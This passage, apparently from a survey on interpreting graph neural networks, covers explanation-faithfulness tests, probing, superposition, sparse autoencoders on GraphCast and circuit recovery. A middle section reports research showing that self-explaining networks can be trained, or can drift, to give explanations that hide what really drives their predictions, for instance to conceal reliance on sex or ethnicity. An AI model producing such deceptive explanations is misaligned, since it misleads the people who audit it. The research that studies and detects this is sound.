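Sometimes only one test makes sense. *PowerGraph* (2024) is a benchmark on cascading failures in power grids, where the explanation is the set of lines that tripped. Those lines don't form a power grid on their own, so the benchmark uses only the removal test. The result can also depend on the test. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) showed in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* that an explanation can be highly faithful by one measure and unfaithful by another.

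### Predictions on unfamiliar graphs

Both tests run the network on graphs unlike those it was trained on. If removing a nitro group lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.30, the network may have relied on that group, or it may just respond erratically to an incomplete molecule. Researchers call this the out-of-distribution problem.

In *NICE*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that even when they masked graphs using the known correct explanation, the network's vectors for the masked graphs differed clearly from those for the originals. They attribute this partly to the mask itself, which multiplies each message by a weight between 0 and 1. This removes information but also makes the messages smaller. Messages in the masked runs were smaller than normal, and the gap widened in deeper layers.

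Their alternative replaces part of each message $m$ with noise $\epsilon$, a vector of the same length in a random direction:

$$\tilde m = \sqrt{\rho}\,m + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\epsilon$$

For a message of length 4 and a weight $\rho$ of 0.25, an ordinary mask shrinks the message to length 1. The noise version keeps a clean part of length 2 and adds a random part of length 3.46, so the average squared length is 4 + 12 = 16, the same as before. An explainer built on this idea raised the average share of correct edges found on eight datasets by 8.67% over the best earlier method. But the method only corrects the size of the messages. Noise also changes their direction, so they still differ from the messages the network processed in training.

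Robust fidelity tests an explanation by deleting random edges from the subgraph or from the rest of the graph, instead of deleting either one whole. These smaller changes should produce graphs that look more like real ones. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) compares robust fidelity with other measures.

*GInX-Eval* removes the edges that an explainer ranked highest, fine-tunes the GNN on the reduced graphs so that they are no longer outside its training distribution, and measures how much accuracy falls. If accuracy does not fall, the removed edges were not needed to predict the label. By this measure, several popular explainers did no better than a random ranking of edges. But fine-tuning produces a different network, which may have learned to use evidence that the original did not use.

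*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Betala and Agarwal, 2026) trains new networks under the guidance of each explainer. The training loss penalises a new network for sensitivity to nodes that the explainer marked as irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues then test the network on a different kind of data, for instance on heavier molecules after training on the lightest quarter. The explainer's score is the relative gain over an unguided network, so raising accuracy from 60% to 66% would score 10%.

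This is a good test of whether an explainer finds the parts of a molecule that actually determine its properties, but a poor test of whether the explainer is faithful to the network. If the original network relied on a shortcut, a faithful explainer would identify the shortcut, the guided networks would learn it too, and the explainer would get a low score despite explaining the original network correctly.

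### Planted motifs

Benchmarks with planted motifs, such as the five-node houses that Ying and colleagues attached to random graphs, seem to avoid these difficulties because the researcher knows the right answer. Bahi notes that a correct explanation is rarely known outside such synthetic data.

Real datasets can also be too easy. In *Explaining Hypergraph Neural Networks*, Su, Duta and colleagues (2024) studied networks for hypergraphs, in which one edge can join any number of nodes. On many real datasets, a model that ignored the edges did about as well as one that used them, and the explanation for a node's prediction was typically just the node itself. Su and colleagues therefore built datasets with planted motifs, where the labels depend on structure.

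Planting a motif in a graph guarantees that the label depends on the motif, but the network may have learned to recognise it from one part of it or from a side effect. In a popular benchmark, every graph contains either a five-node house or a five-node ring. The house has a triangular roof and the ring has no triangle, so a network might detect only the roof. A faithful explanation would then consist of the roof's three nodes, and the benchmark would count the other two as missing. The network might also predict "ring" whenever it detects no roof, and then no part of the ring would explain the prediction.

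The House-X decoys described earlier show that networks do take such shortcuts. But for two other classes in the same dataset, a plain house and five nodes all joined to one another, the graph that Wang and Shen generated matched the planted motif exactly. So a benchmark's ground-truth explanations may describe a network well for one class and badly for another.

### Trivial explanations

Some GNNs produce an explanation as part of every prediction. An extractor $e$ reads the graph and picks a subgraph, and a classifier $g$ predicts the label from that subgraph alone:

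$$f(G) = g(e(G))$$

Giving the classifier only the explanation as input does not guarantee that the explanation is faithful. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) tested three designs that do this and found that their faithfulness was far from perfect and varied by task.

In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) define a trivial explanation as a smallest subgraph that gets the same label as the whole graph. They prove that, for several of these networks, the training loss is lowest exactly when every explanation is trivial. The proof assumes idealised conditions in which the network is always accurate, the extractor either keeps or drops each edge completely, and the classifier gives the true label for any graph it receives.

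A triangle illustrates the problem with trivial explanations. If one network accepts a graph when it has at least one edge, and another accepts a graph when every node has an edge, both accept the triangle.

| Rule | Trivial explanation | Smallest subgraph that guarantees the label |
|---|---|---|
| At least one edge | One edge | One edge |
| Every node has an edge | One edge | Two edges |

A subgraph guarantees the label if the label stays the same no matter which part of the original graph is put back. Under the second rule, a single edge doesn't guarantee the label, because putting back the third node without its edges would make the network reject the graph. Yet the trivial explanation is one edge for both networks. The two networks have the same trivial explanations for every graph on which they agree, so nobody could tell them apart by collecting these explanations.

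The result can also be misleading. For example, the second network rejects a graph of three nodes whose only edge joins the first and second, because the third node has no edge. But any node considered on its own has no edge, so the first node is also a valid trivial explanation, even though it has an edge in the full graph.

Trivial explanations can also fail the removal test. Under the first rule, removing one edge of the triangle leaves two, so the prediction stays the same. The explanation therefore has zero necessity, and the way Azzolin and colleagues combine sufficiency and necessity makes its overall faithfulness zero too. That score seems harsh, because one edge is enough under this rule and only an explanation that lists every edge could have a necessity score above zero. The failure to distinguish the two rules is a more serious problem, because people ask for an explanation to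 learn which rule the network follows.

This problem does not arise when the label depends only on whether the graph contains a certain motif, because the trivial explanation of a positive prediction then also guarantees the label. Many chemical tasks resemble this case, unlike tasks whose label depends on a rule about every node or about what the graph lacks.

### Explanations that encode the answer

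The proof assumes that the classifier gives the true label for any subgraph it receives. In practice, the extractor and classifier learn together, and Azzolin and colleagues (2026) showed that they can learn a code in which the extractor's choice of subgraph indicates the label to the classifier.

In one example, each graph contains red and blue nodes, and its label is positive if blue nodes outnumber red ones. Each graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which don't affect the label. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then return the violet node as the explanation if there are more blue ones and the green node otherwise. The classifier only has to learn that violet means positive and green means negative. The network then classifies every graph correctly, but its explanations never include the red and blue nodes that determine the label.

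These explanations don't show how the network reached its answer. Every graph contains green and violet nodes, so the extractor can't have used them to work out which label was correct. A code that swapped the two colors would work just as well. Azzolin and colleagues prove that such a code can reach the lowest possible loss in five self-explaining designs, provided that every graph contains a suitable node for each class.

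They also deliberately trained networks to do this, by adding a loss term that rewards a chosen explanation. In 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and design, the explanations scored at least 92% for matching the chosen ones. One network classified the sentiment of sentences with 82.6% accuracy while its explanations highlighted punctuation, compared with 84.0% accuracy for the normal version. A company that controls training could use this method to hide its network's reliance on a protected attribute such as sex or ethnicity.

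The same thing can happen unintentionally. The networks in the next table were trained in the usual way, though with settings that favoured small explanations. GSAT, SMGNN and DIR are self-explaining designs. The digits are handwritten numerals converted into graphs of image patches. The last three columns give the share of explanations that each test rejected as insufficient.

| Task and network | Accuracy | What the explanations highlighted | Keep-only test | Random edge removal | EST |
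|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, SMGNN | 98.9% | Green and violet nodes | 54.1% | 77.6% | 86.8% |
| Digits, SMGNN | 86.8% | Background | 68.9% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| Digits, GSAT | 94.7% | The digit | 1.3% | 5.3% | 2.4% |
| Sentences, DIR | 82.5% | Punctuation and common words | 37.8% | 14.4% | 49.5% |
| Sentences, SMGNN | 83.0% | Emotional words | 1.7% | 4.4% | 4.3% |
| Sentences, GSAT | 84.0% | The whole sentence | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

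The two digit networks show how little accuracy reveals. Both classify most digits correctly, but only GSAT's explanations point to the digit.

Azzolin and colleagues propose the extension sufficiency test (EST), which keeps the explanation, adds back various parts of the graph, and rejects the explanation if any of the resulting graphs gets a different label. The colour task shows how this catches bad explanations that other tests miss. Suppose the explanation is the green node. When only that node remains, blue nodes don't outnumber red ones, so the extractor returns green again and the explanation passes the keep-only test. Deleting edges doesn't reveal the problem either, because the network only counts nodes. But if EST adds back some blue nodes and no red ones, the prediction flips.

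On the networks trained to give false explanations, each of the older tests the researchers tried had settings where it rejected few or almost none of the explanations. In those settings, EST rejected at least about half with 50 altered graphs per explanation and up to about 65% with more, so many still passed. EST can also reject a faithful explanation because one of the altered graphs is out of distribution. Azzolin and colleagues accept these false alarms so that fewer users are deceived. EST also can't detect padding, so GSAT's explanations of sentences, which left nothing out, passed every time.

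### Feeding an explanation back

When a self-explaining network is given only the part of the graph it selected as important, it often doesn't select the same part again, as it should if that part is what matters. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) investigates why this happens.

The immediate cause is message passing. The extractor scores an edge using the vectors of the nodes at its ends. The first explanation weakens some edges, so nodes receive different messages on the second pass and the scores change. This doesn't explain why some edges keep their scores. In the benchmark of houses and rings, the edges of the planted motifs were mostly stable, and most of the changes were in a subset of the other edges.

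Tai and colleagues suggest that the network gives some edges a lasting signal, for or against, while the scores of the rest depend on their surroundings. They measured the correlation between how much an edge's score changed and how much the scores of neighbouring edges changed. For motif edges, this correlation rose as they increased the pressure for small explanations. At the strongest setting, it could exceed the correlation for other edges, and accuracy had fallen from around 95–97% to 81%. This fits the idea that a network forced to give too small an explanation can no longer mark even the important edges reliably. But neighbouring edges share a node, so their scores would tend to change together under many other hypotheses too. The researchers also inferred the signals from the scores and did not locate them in the network's activations.

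The inconsistency is useful even if the theory is wrong. Tai and colleagues lower the score $m$ of each edge according to how much it changed, $\Delta s$, between the two passes:

$$\tilde m = \max\big(0,\ (1-\eta\,\Delta s)\,m\big)$$

Suppose a motif edge scores 0.80 and then 0.78, while an irrelevant edge scores 0.90 and then 0.40. With $\eta = 1$, their corrected scores are 0.784 and 0.45, so the motif edge correctly ranks higher. The correction needs no training and adds about 4–6% to the computing time. Tai and colleagues report that it consistently improved the explanations.

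An explanation can be consistent and still not be faithful. In the colour task, an extractor that receives only the green node always returns the green node, but this explanation has nothing to do with how the network counted the colours.

### Exact contributions from each node

A different response is to do without the extractor and build a network whose output is already a sum of contributions. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, do this by replacing the usual layers with B-cos transforms, which come from work on image networks. For an input vector $x$ and a weight vector $\hat w$ of length 1, a B-cos unit outputs

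$$\lVert x\rVert\,|\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B}\,\text{sgn}\big(\cos(x,\hat w)\big) = |\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B-1}\,\hat w^\top x$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary weighted sum, scaled down when the input and the weights point in different directions. With $B = 1$ there is no scaling and the unit is linear. Groß and colleagues mostly use $B = 2$. If nodes add up their messages, the whole network can be written as $W(x)\,x$, where the matrix $W(x)$ depends on the input graph. Multiplying each node attribute by its entry in this matrix gives contributions that add up exactly to the output.

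This lowers accuracy somewhat on real molecules. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1. The ordinary network is a GIN, a common design that sums its messages.

| Task | Ordinary GIN | B-cos | GSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| House or ring | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Halogens on a benzene ring | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Digits | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Node groups in artificial networks | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
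| Activity against lung cancer cells | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Inhibition of HIV | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The gain on digits may be smaller than it looks, because another table in the paper puts the ordinary GIN at about 0.90.

Three of these datasets have a known answer, such as the eight atoms that make up the ring and its two halogens. Groß and colleagues took the same number of top-ranked nodes from each method and measured their overlap with the known answer using intersection over union, the metric used in *GAN Dissection*. Integrated gradients, one of the methods compared, adds up gradients as the node attributes go from zero to their real values.

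| Method | House or ring | Halogens | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| GSAT | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| B-cos | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

Each B-cos explanation took about a millisecond, and GNNExplainer took roughly 270 to 470 times as long. But as Groß and colleagues acknowledge, the scores measure plausibility, meaning agreement with the expected answer. The comparison also involves different networks, because GNNExplainer and integrated gradients explained the ordinary GIN. If that network relied on something other than the marked nodes, a faithful explanation of it would have scored badly.

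Groß and colleagues base their claim of faithfulness on the contributions summing exactly to the network's output. These contributions have the advantage of coming from the network's own computation rather than from a second model. But exactness alone isn't enough, since ordinary ReLU networks can be rewritten in much the same way. B-cos adds pressure for the weights to align with the input, which makes the contributions easier to interpret.

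As with the feature graphs for FLUX, an exact sum doesn't predict what would happen if the input were different. Suppose a unit with $B = 2$ and weights (1, 0) adds up two nodes, node A with attributes (3, 0) and node B with attributes (0, 4). The input is (3, 4), its cosine with the weights is 0.6, and the output is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The decomposition attributes all of this to node A and exactly 0 to node B. But removing node B changes the input to (3, 0), which raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3. Node B had lowered the output by 1.2 by reducing the weight applied to node A, and the decomposition doesn't attribute that effect to node B.

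Similarly, edges get no contributions of their own, because they affect the output only through $W(x)$. If two molecules have the same atoms joined in different ways, a chemist can compare what each atom contributed, but she can't tell from the sum which bond made the difference.

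## What do the hidden layers of a graph neural network represent?

An explanatory subgraph shows which part of a molecule led to a prediction, but not what the network computed from that part. Two GNNs could rely on the same atoms while one detects a ring and the other only counts carbons. To tell them apart, researchers have to study the vectors that message passing produces at each layer.

### Chemical properties

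In *Probing Graph Representations*, Akhondzadeh, Lingam and Bojchevski (2023) fitted linear probes to six networks trained to predict one property of molecules, an energy gap between electron levels. Two of the networks, GCN and GIN, use ordinary message passing. The other four are graph transformers, which use attention to let distant atoms exchange information directly. The probes tested for ten chemical groups, such as benzene rings, and for five measures of the molecule's three-dimensional shape, although the networks received only atoms and bonds as input.

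The table gives average scores for trained networks and for the same designs with random weights. The AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a molecule with the group above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The baseline in the first row adds up the raw node attributes without a network.

| Source of the vectors | Groups (AUC), trained | Groups, random weights | Shape (R²), trained | Shape, random weights |
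|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw node attributes | 0.844 | – | 0.404 | – |
| GCN | 0.925 | 0.905 | – | – |
| GIN | 0.799 | 0.897 | −139.4 | −0.552 |
| Graphormer | 0.965 | 0.975 | 0.417 | −0.279 |
| GRPE | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.610 | 0.186 |
| GraphGPS | 0.971 | 0.981 | 0.505 | 0.541 |
| TokenGT | 0.993 | 0.963 | 0.589 | 0.083 |

The shape probes for GCN did not converge, and the large negative score for GIN means its probes did far worse than always guessing the mean.

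Akhondzadeh and colleagues conclude that graph transformers learn more chemistry than message-passing networks. The random-weight columns weaken this conclusion for chemical groups, because training raised the score in only two of the six designs. Most of the transformers' advantage there therefore comes from their design. The evidence of learning is stronger for shape, where training helped three of the four transformers, but Graphormer barely beat the raw attributes. The clearest gains were for measures that don't depend only on a molecule's size. For asphericity, which measures how far a molecule departs from a sphere, the raw attributes scored 0.15 and GRPE scored 0.49.

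The researchers also replaced the nitro group in each molecule with hydrogen and compared the activation vectors of the two versions by subtracting one from the other. In both GCN and GraphGPS, the differences pointed in much the same direction across molecules, and a linear probe separated the two sets with an AUC of 0.99. Because the researchers edited the molecules rather than the activations, the test doesn't show whether later layers use that direction. They leave editing the activations to future work.

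Graph transformers also have attention weights between atoms. If atom A attends to B with a weight of 0.5 in layer 2, and B attends to C with a weight of 0.4 in layer 1, the route from C to A has a weight of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Multiplying the layers' attention matrices adds up all such routes and gives an attention graph, which may look quite different from the molecule's bonds. Like the heat maps for prompt words, this graph doesn't show what information passes along each route.

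### Properties of the graph itself

Pelletreau-Duris, van Bakel and Cochez (2024), in *Do Graph Neural Network States Contain Graph Properties?*, probed for quantities from graph theory instead of chemistry. They built 2,000 artificial graphs, each containing a 3 × 3 grid, a five-node house, or both, and trained GNNs to detect whether both were present. A grid contains four squares and a house contains one, so a network could solve the task by checking whether a graph has five squares in total.

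The best network, a GIN, classified every test graph correctly, and the probes predicted the number of squares better than any other property. The probe result is weaker evidence of counting than it seems, because the number of squares is closely tied to the label. If half the graphs contain both a grid and a house, and the rest are split evenly between grid only and house only, a probe for the number of squares would reach an R² of about 0.58 even if the network represented only the label. More convincingly, one of the GIN's later layers also separated grid-only graphs from house-only graphs, which the label doesn't require.

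On ClinTox, a set of 1,491 drug compounds labelled by toxicity, the average number of bonds per atom was the easiest property to read, with an R² of 0.81 just after the network combined its node vectors. Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues argue that the network uses this property because it reflects how atoms bond and hence how stable a molecule is. However, even with random weights, one round of message passing can expose the number of neighbours, as the four-node example in the introduction showed. By the last hidden layer, the probe for bonds per atom no longer converged, and the R² for another leading property had fallen from 0.74 to 0.07. The network may have used the information and then discarded it, or never used it.

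### Using probes to find out why a network fails

Message passing can erase the information a network needs. Too many rounds make all the node vectors alike, which is called oversmoothing. Even the first round can erase information if linked nodes tend to have different labels, which is called heterophily. Suppose two linked nodes hold −1 and +1, which indicate their labels. If each node averages its value with its neighbour's, both end up with 0. It matters which problem has occurred, because oversmoothing is treated with fewer layers, while heterophily requires a different way of combining messages.

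Bao, Gonzàlez I Català and Liò (2026), in *Diagnosing GNN Failure Modes with Layer-Wise Probe Entropy*, fitted a probe for the node labels at every layer and measured how uncertain its predictions were:

$$\tilde H = -\frac{1}{\log C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \log p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability the probe gives to class $c$, and $C$ is the number of classes. With two classes, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give an entropy of 1, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.47.

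On Cora, a network of linked scientific papers, message passing lowered the entropy and raised the probe's accuracy. On the Roman-Empire dataset, it raised the entropy and lowered the accuracy. A standard measure of smoothing, which compares the vectors of linked nodes, fell sharply on both datasets, so it did not distinguish helpful from harmful smoothing. Across 12 datasets and two GNN designs, the change in entropy from input to output had a correlation of −0.67 with the change in accuracy, compared with −0.07 for the smoothing measure.

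To separate the two failures, Bao and colleagues generated graphs with 500 nodes and compared a four-layer network with a ten-layer one. When only 11% of edges joined nodes with the same label, entropy rose from the first layer in both networks. When 87% did, entropy fell in the shallow network but still rose from the first layer in the deep one, so anyone who examined only the deep network could mistake one failure for the other.

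A fitted probe's entropy can be measured on new nodes without labels, but the probe can assign high confidence to the wrong class. For individual nodes, Bao and colleagues measured how closely entropy followed the probe's confidence in the true class from layer to layer. In four-layer GCNs, the correlation averaged 0.63 on datasets where linked nodes usually share a label, but only 0.13 on heterophilous datasets, where they often don't. Entropy is therefore less reliable for detecting failures related to heterophily, one of the two kinds it is meant to detect.

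### Superposition in graph networks

Probes can find several properties in a layer without showing whether each has its own direction. In *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025) measured how much the directions overlap. They extracted a feature for each class of graph by averaging its members' vectors to get a centroid. For properties of single nodes, such as belonging to a triangle, they fitted linear probes and used each probe's weights as the feature's direction. They dropped any feature that the network had not reliably learned.

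Their first measure is the number of features per direction in use:

$$\text{SI} = \frac{k}{\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\right)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of features. The values $p_i$ are the singular values of the feature matrix, scaled to add up to 1, and they describe how evenly the features spread along its main axes. An SI of 1 means that the features don't have to share. A further measure compares the angles between the features with the best possible arrangement:

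$$\text{WNO} = \frac{\overline{\cos^2}-\mu}{1/d-\mu}, \qquad \mu=\max\left(0,\frac{k-d}{d(k-1)}\right)$$

The term $\overline{\cos^2}$ is the average squared cosine between pairs of features, $d$ is the number of dimensions they effectively use, and $\mu$ is a lower limit on the average. A score of 0 is ideal, and random directions would score 1.

The three features packed into two units in the introduction show why both measures are useful.

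| Arrangement of three features in a plane | SI | WNO |
|---|---|---|
| 120 degrees apart | 1.5 | 0 |
| Two identical, one at right angles to them | 1.5 | 0.33 |

Both arrangements put three features into two dimensions, but the first lets an inspector tell all three apart.

Pertl and colleagues first varied the width of the last message-passing layer. Their graphs were chains of 20 nodes with 16 possible node types, and the task was to report which types appeared on two neighbouring nodes. As the layer widened, overlap fell, rose again at about 16 units, and then fell once more. They suggest that at about this width the network uses extra units to form new features before it spreads the existing ones apart. In wide networks, the centroids for whole graphs came close to the ideal arrangement, while node features often remained packed no better than at random.

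Another task tested the effect of graph structure. The networks had to detect whether a graph contained both a triangle and a hexagon, or both a square and a pentagon. Each layer had 16 units, four times as many as needed to represent the four shapes. The table gives the share of runs in which at least two shapes had almost the same direction (absolute cosine above 0.9). Mean and max pooling each combine the node vectors into one vector for the graph.

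| Network | Node features, mean pooling | Node features, max pooling | Graph features, mean pooling | Graph features, max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 87.8% | 78.8% | 44.9% | 20.2% |
| GAT | 64.1% | 63.0% | 10.0% | 12.2% |
| GIN | 44.4% | 41.2% | 1.1% | 9.2% |

The networks usually represented triangles in the same direction as squares, and pentagons in the same direction as hexagons. Pertl and colleagues attribute this overlap to message passing, which detects loops through walks that return to their starting node, so detectors for loops of similar length reuse many of the same walks. Lack of space can't explain the overlap. Many of the networks with overlapping node features still classified graphs accurately.

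They recommend sharper pooling, closer to a maximum than a mean, to reduce the sharing. The table supports this for GCN. For GAT's node features, the one-point difference is well within what chance could produce in 250 runs. For graph features, sharing increased in both GAT and GIN. In the experiments on chains, sharper pooling made features line up more closely with single units, which would make the units easier to label.

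Some networks also used fewer dimensions than they had features, even though more dimensions were available. One cause is the ReLU function, which can set a unit to zero for every graph in the dataset, leaving it unused. Replacing the final ReLU with a version that lets small negative values through made these dead units much rarer.

### Features of the weather

GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, is the largest GNN covered here that researchers have examined in this way. It has 36.7 million weights. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and predicts the state six hours ahead. Inside the model, 40,962 nodes cover the globe, and 16 layers of message passing update a vector of 512 numbers at each node.

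In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the node vectors of GraphCast's layer 8. Running GraphCast on 40 years of weather at six-hour intervals gave them 2.39 billion vectors. The SAE they studied most closely represents each vector as a sum of 32 active features from a dictionary of 4,096.

Some features followed tropical cyclones or atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air. Others were active over rainforests during the day, or over deserts in the early morning. Two tracked the extent of sea ice in the Arctic and Antarctic, although GraphCast neither receives nor predicts sea ice. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model infers the ice from other variables, but caution that they have shown only a correlation. Sea ice grows and shrinks with the seasons, so a feature for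 cold polar surfaces could track it almost as well.

An SAE trained on a GraphCast with random weights also produced features with daily and yearly cycles, so such cycles alone are not evidence of learning. The strongest features from the random model mainly marked fixed regions of the globe, while those from the trained model looked much more like weather. A few of the trained model's features followed GraphCast's own grid. GraphCast builds the grid's nodes in several stages, from coarse to fine, and these features apparently reflect the extra long-range links that nodes from the early stages have.

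### Testing a cyclone feature

To find the best cyclone feature, MacMillan and Ouellette fitted a separate probe to each feature, using existing hand-labelled storm maps. They scored the probes with F1, the same calculation as the Dice coefficient used earlier for object outlines. The best feature scored 0.48, which is high for an event that covers only about one node in 10,000.

The best single unit scored 0.01 for cyclones, so no one unit represents them, but a probe that combined all 512 units might have done as well as the SAE feature. The SAE's advantage depended on the phenomenon. For atmospheric rivers, a single unit reached 0.30, close to the scores of most of the SAEs. For blocking, in which a weather pattern stays in place for days, no feature scored above 0.1.

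MacMillan and Ouellette then changed the cyclone feature during a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida (2021). At every six-hour step, they multiplied the feature's strength by $1+\gamma$, with $\gamma$ between −0.5 and 0.5, and left unchanged the part of the activations that the SAE could not reconstruct. The higher $\gamma$ was, the stronger the storm. It kept roughly the same path and still faded over land, except at $\gamma = 0.5$, where it grew without limit. These edits are smaller than those in FLUX, where researchers multiplied features by −15 or less. Multiplication also leaves a feature at zero wherever it is inactive, so the test can't show whether the feature could create a storm in calm weather.

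Weather offers a check that image models lack, because the edited forecast should still obey physics. Around the eye of a cyclone, the pressure force must balance the forces that come from the wind's circular motion and the Earth's rotation:

$$g\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{v^2}{r} + fv$$

The left-hand side is the inward push, calculated from the slope of a constant-pressure surface at height $Z$. On the right, $v$ is the wind speed, $r$ is the distance from the eye, and $f$ depends on latitude. Suppose the wind is 50 metres per second at 50 kilometres from the eye, and $f$ is 0.00007. The right-hand side is then 0.05 + 0.0035 = 0.0535. If an edit raises the wind to 55, the right-hand side becomes 0.0644, so the slope must be about 20% steeper. An edit that raised the wind speed without steepening the slope would fail this test.

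For moderate values of $\gamma$, GraphCast's wind and pressure changed together as the equation requires. The forecasts also roughly conserved mass. This is good evidence that the feature connects to the model's treatment of whole storms. MacMillan and Ouellette point out that later layers might instead correct any unphysical change, whatever its source. Repeating the test with unrelated features would help distinguish these explanations.

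### Checking features against storm records

In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five sparse autoencoders at each of GraphCast's 16 layers, starting from different random weights. They compared the resulting features with the position, intensity and pressure pattern of 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019, at 2,115 points in time. The cyclone records they used give each storm's centre and the extent of its strong winds.

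In one SAE at layer 8, the best feature for position had a median F1 of 0.51, and the next best had 0.20. The correlation between the best feature's strength and the depth of low pressure around the storm was 0.64. But these results depended partly on the SAE's random initialization. Across the five SAEs at that layer, the best feature's score ranged from 0.35 to 0.51, and in one case its lead over the runner-up was only 0.03. In another comparison, the feature that best matched position was not the one that best matched pressure. A researcher who trained only one SAE might therefore wrongly conclude that GraphCast has a single cyclone feature. In all the SAEs, Liu and colleagues found several features related to each property, some of them shared between position and pressure.

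To test whether the features describe the present storm or the predicted one, they also compared each layer's best position feature, kept fixed, with the storm's position now and six hours later. The features matched the present position at least as well as the later one in the first seven layers, but matched the later one better from layer 8 onwards. GraphCast forecasts six hours ahead, so one would expect this if its layers gradually move the storm forward.

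*Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026), by Beylich, Tempest and colleagues, reports a similar result for whole forecasts. They decoded hidden states from different depths of GraphCast and two other weather models into weather maps. Each layer encodes the weather differently, so they first trained a linear conversion into the form that the model's decoder takes as input. All three models refined the forecast from large patterns to small ones. Large patterns obeyed physical balances throughout, while small ones came closer to balance with each block of layers. Some of this structure may come from the conversion itself, because its training rewards useful maps.

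Storm records are a better check than labels chosen by eye because they let a researcher count every storm that a feature missed and every false alarm. For example, the best layer 8 feature scored 0.85 when Hurricane Dorian was near its peak but was weak and patchy while the storm was forming, which someone who looked only at its strongest activations would not have noticed.

Using measurements still involves human choices, since someone had to decide to look for cyclones. The pressure data also came from ERA5, the weather archive on which GraphCast was trained, so they are not independent of the model. Liu and colleagues add that their comparisons show that features match storms, but not that GraphCast uses those features in its forecasts. Only the intervention on Ida addresses whether it does, and that intervention involved one SAE.

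### Dictionaries that respect symmetry

Many graphs have symmetries that an SAE can waste entries on. If a molecule turns in space, its chemistry stays the same, but some networks' activations turn with it. An ordinary SAE may then learn a separate feature for each orientation of the same group. An equivariant SAE builds the symmetry into the dictionary, so that turning the input changes the feature strengths in a fixed, known way:

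$$z(R_g h) = P_g\, z(h)$$

Here $g$ is a rotation, $R_g$ is its effect on the activation $h$, and $P_g$ rearranges the feature strengths $z$. For example, with quarter turns in a plane, the dictionary stores one direction, (1, 0), and generates (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) from it. An activation $h = (3, 0)$ gives $z = (3, 0, 0, 0)$. A quarter turn changes $h$ to (0, 3) and $z$ to (0, 3, 0, 0). Someone studying the features can label the four entries of $z$ as one feature in four orientations.

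An SAE that uses the same dictionary at every node, like the one trained on GraphCast, already respects one symmetry, because renumbering the nodes only reorders the results. Building in further symmetries helps only if the network has them too. Forcing GraphCast's features to be the same everywhere on the globe could remove the ones tied to the grid, but it could also hide real differences between land and sea or between the poles and the tropics.

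### Recovering a known algorithm

For some smaller tasks, such as running a textbook algorithm, researchers know in advance what the network should compute, whereas nobody has a list of the correct features for weather. In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) used GNNs trained on such algorithms to test a method that searches for circuits automatically.

The main example is the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds the shortest distance from a source node to every other node. The source starts with a distance of 0 and every other node with a very large number. In every round, each node adds each neighbour's distance to the length of the edge between them, then keeps the smallest of these sums and its own current distance. Suppose S is the source, with edges S–A of length 4, S–B of length 1, B–A of length 2 and A–C of length 5.

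| | S | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| After round 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1000 |
| After round 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 9 |

In round 2, A's distance drops to 1 + 2 = 3 through the shorter route via B. C's distance is 4 + 5 = 9 because it is calculated from A's distance in round 1. A third round would lower C's distance to 8.

This algorithm is message passing that merges messages by taking their minimum, so a two-layer GNN can carry out two rounds of it. He and colleagues trained a two-layer GNN on graphs of up to six nodes, with a penalty on the total size of the weights, and tested it on graphs of up to 200. Nerem and others had already shown that such training should produce this algorithm, and predicted that it needs only 10 weights.

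MINAR looks for the important connections between units as follows.

1. Run the network on a graph, then on a corrupted copy with the same nodes and edges. Here the copy had edge lengths of zero, and the starting values of the source and the other nodes were swapped.
2. Score each connection by multiplying the change in the sending unit's activation by the gradient of the loss at the receiving unit. If the activation changes from 2 to 5 and the gradient is 0.4, the score is 1.2.
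3. Average the scores over all nodes and graphs, because a GNN uses the same units at every node.
4. Start from the highest-scoring connections and extend each one to the highest-scoring complete path from input to output.

The method recovered the predicted 10 connections out of 18,240. With only those connections, the network had a test error of 0.0545, slightly better than the 0.0578 it had with all of them. Without them, the network stopped working and the error rose to 21,871. The exact size of that error is not meaningful, because the error measure divides by the network's prediction and grows enormously when predictions are close to zero.

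Recovering the algorithm means more here than finding units that matter, because the circuit has the size and form that theory predicted, it does the task alone, and the network fails without it. But the search was easy because the penalty during training had already shrunk almost all the other weights, so choosing the largest weights found the same circuit. The whole network worked on the test graphs after about 1,000 passes through the training data, but the final circuit did not work alone until about 3,000. Before that, the network needed a larger circuit.

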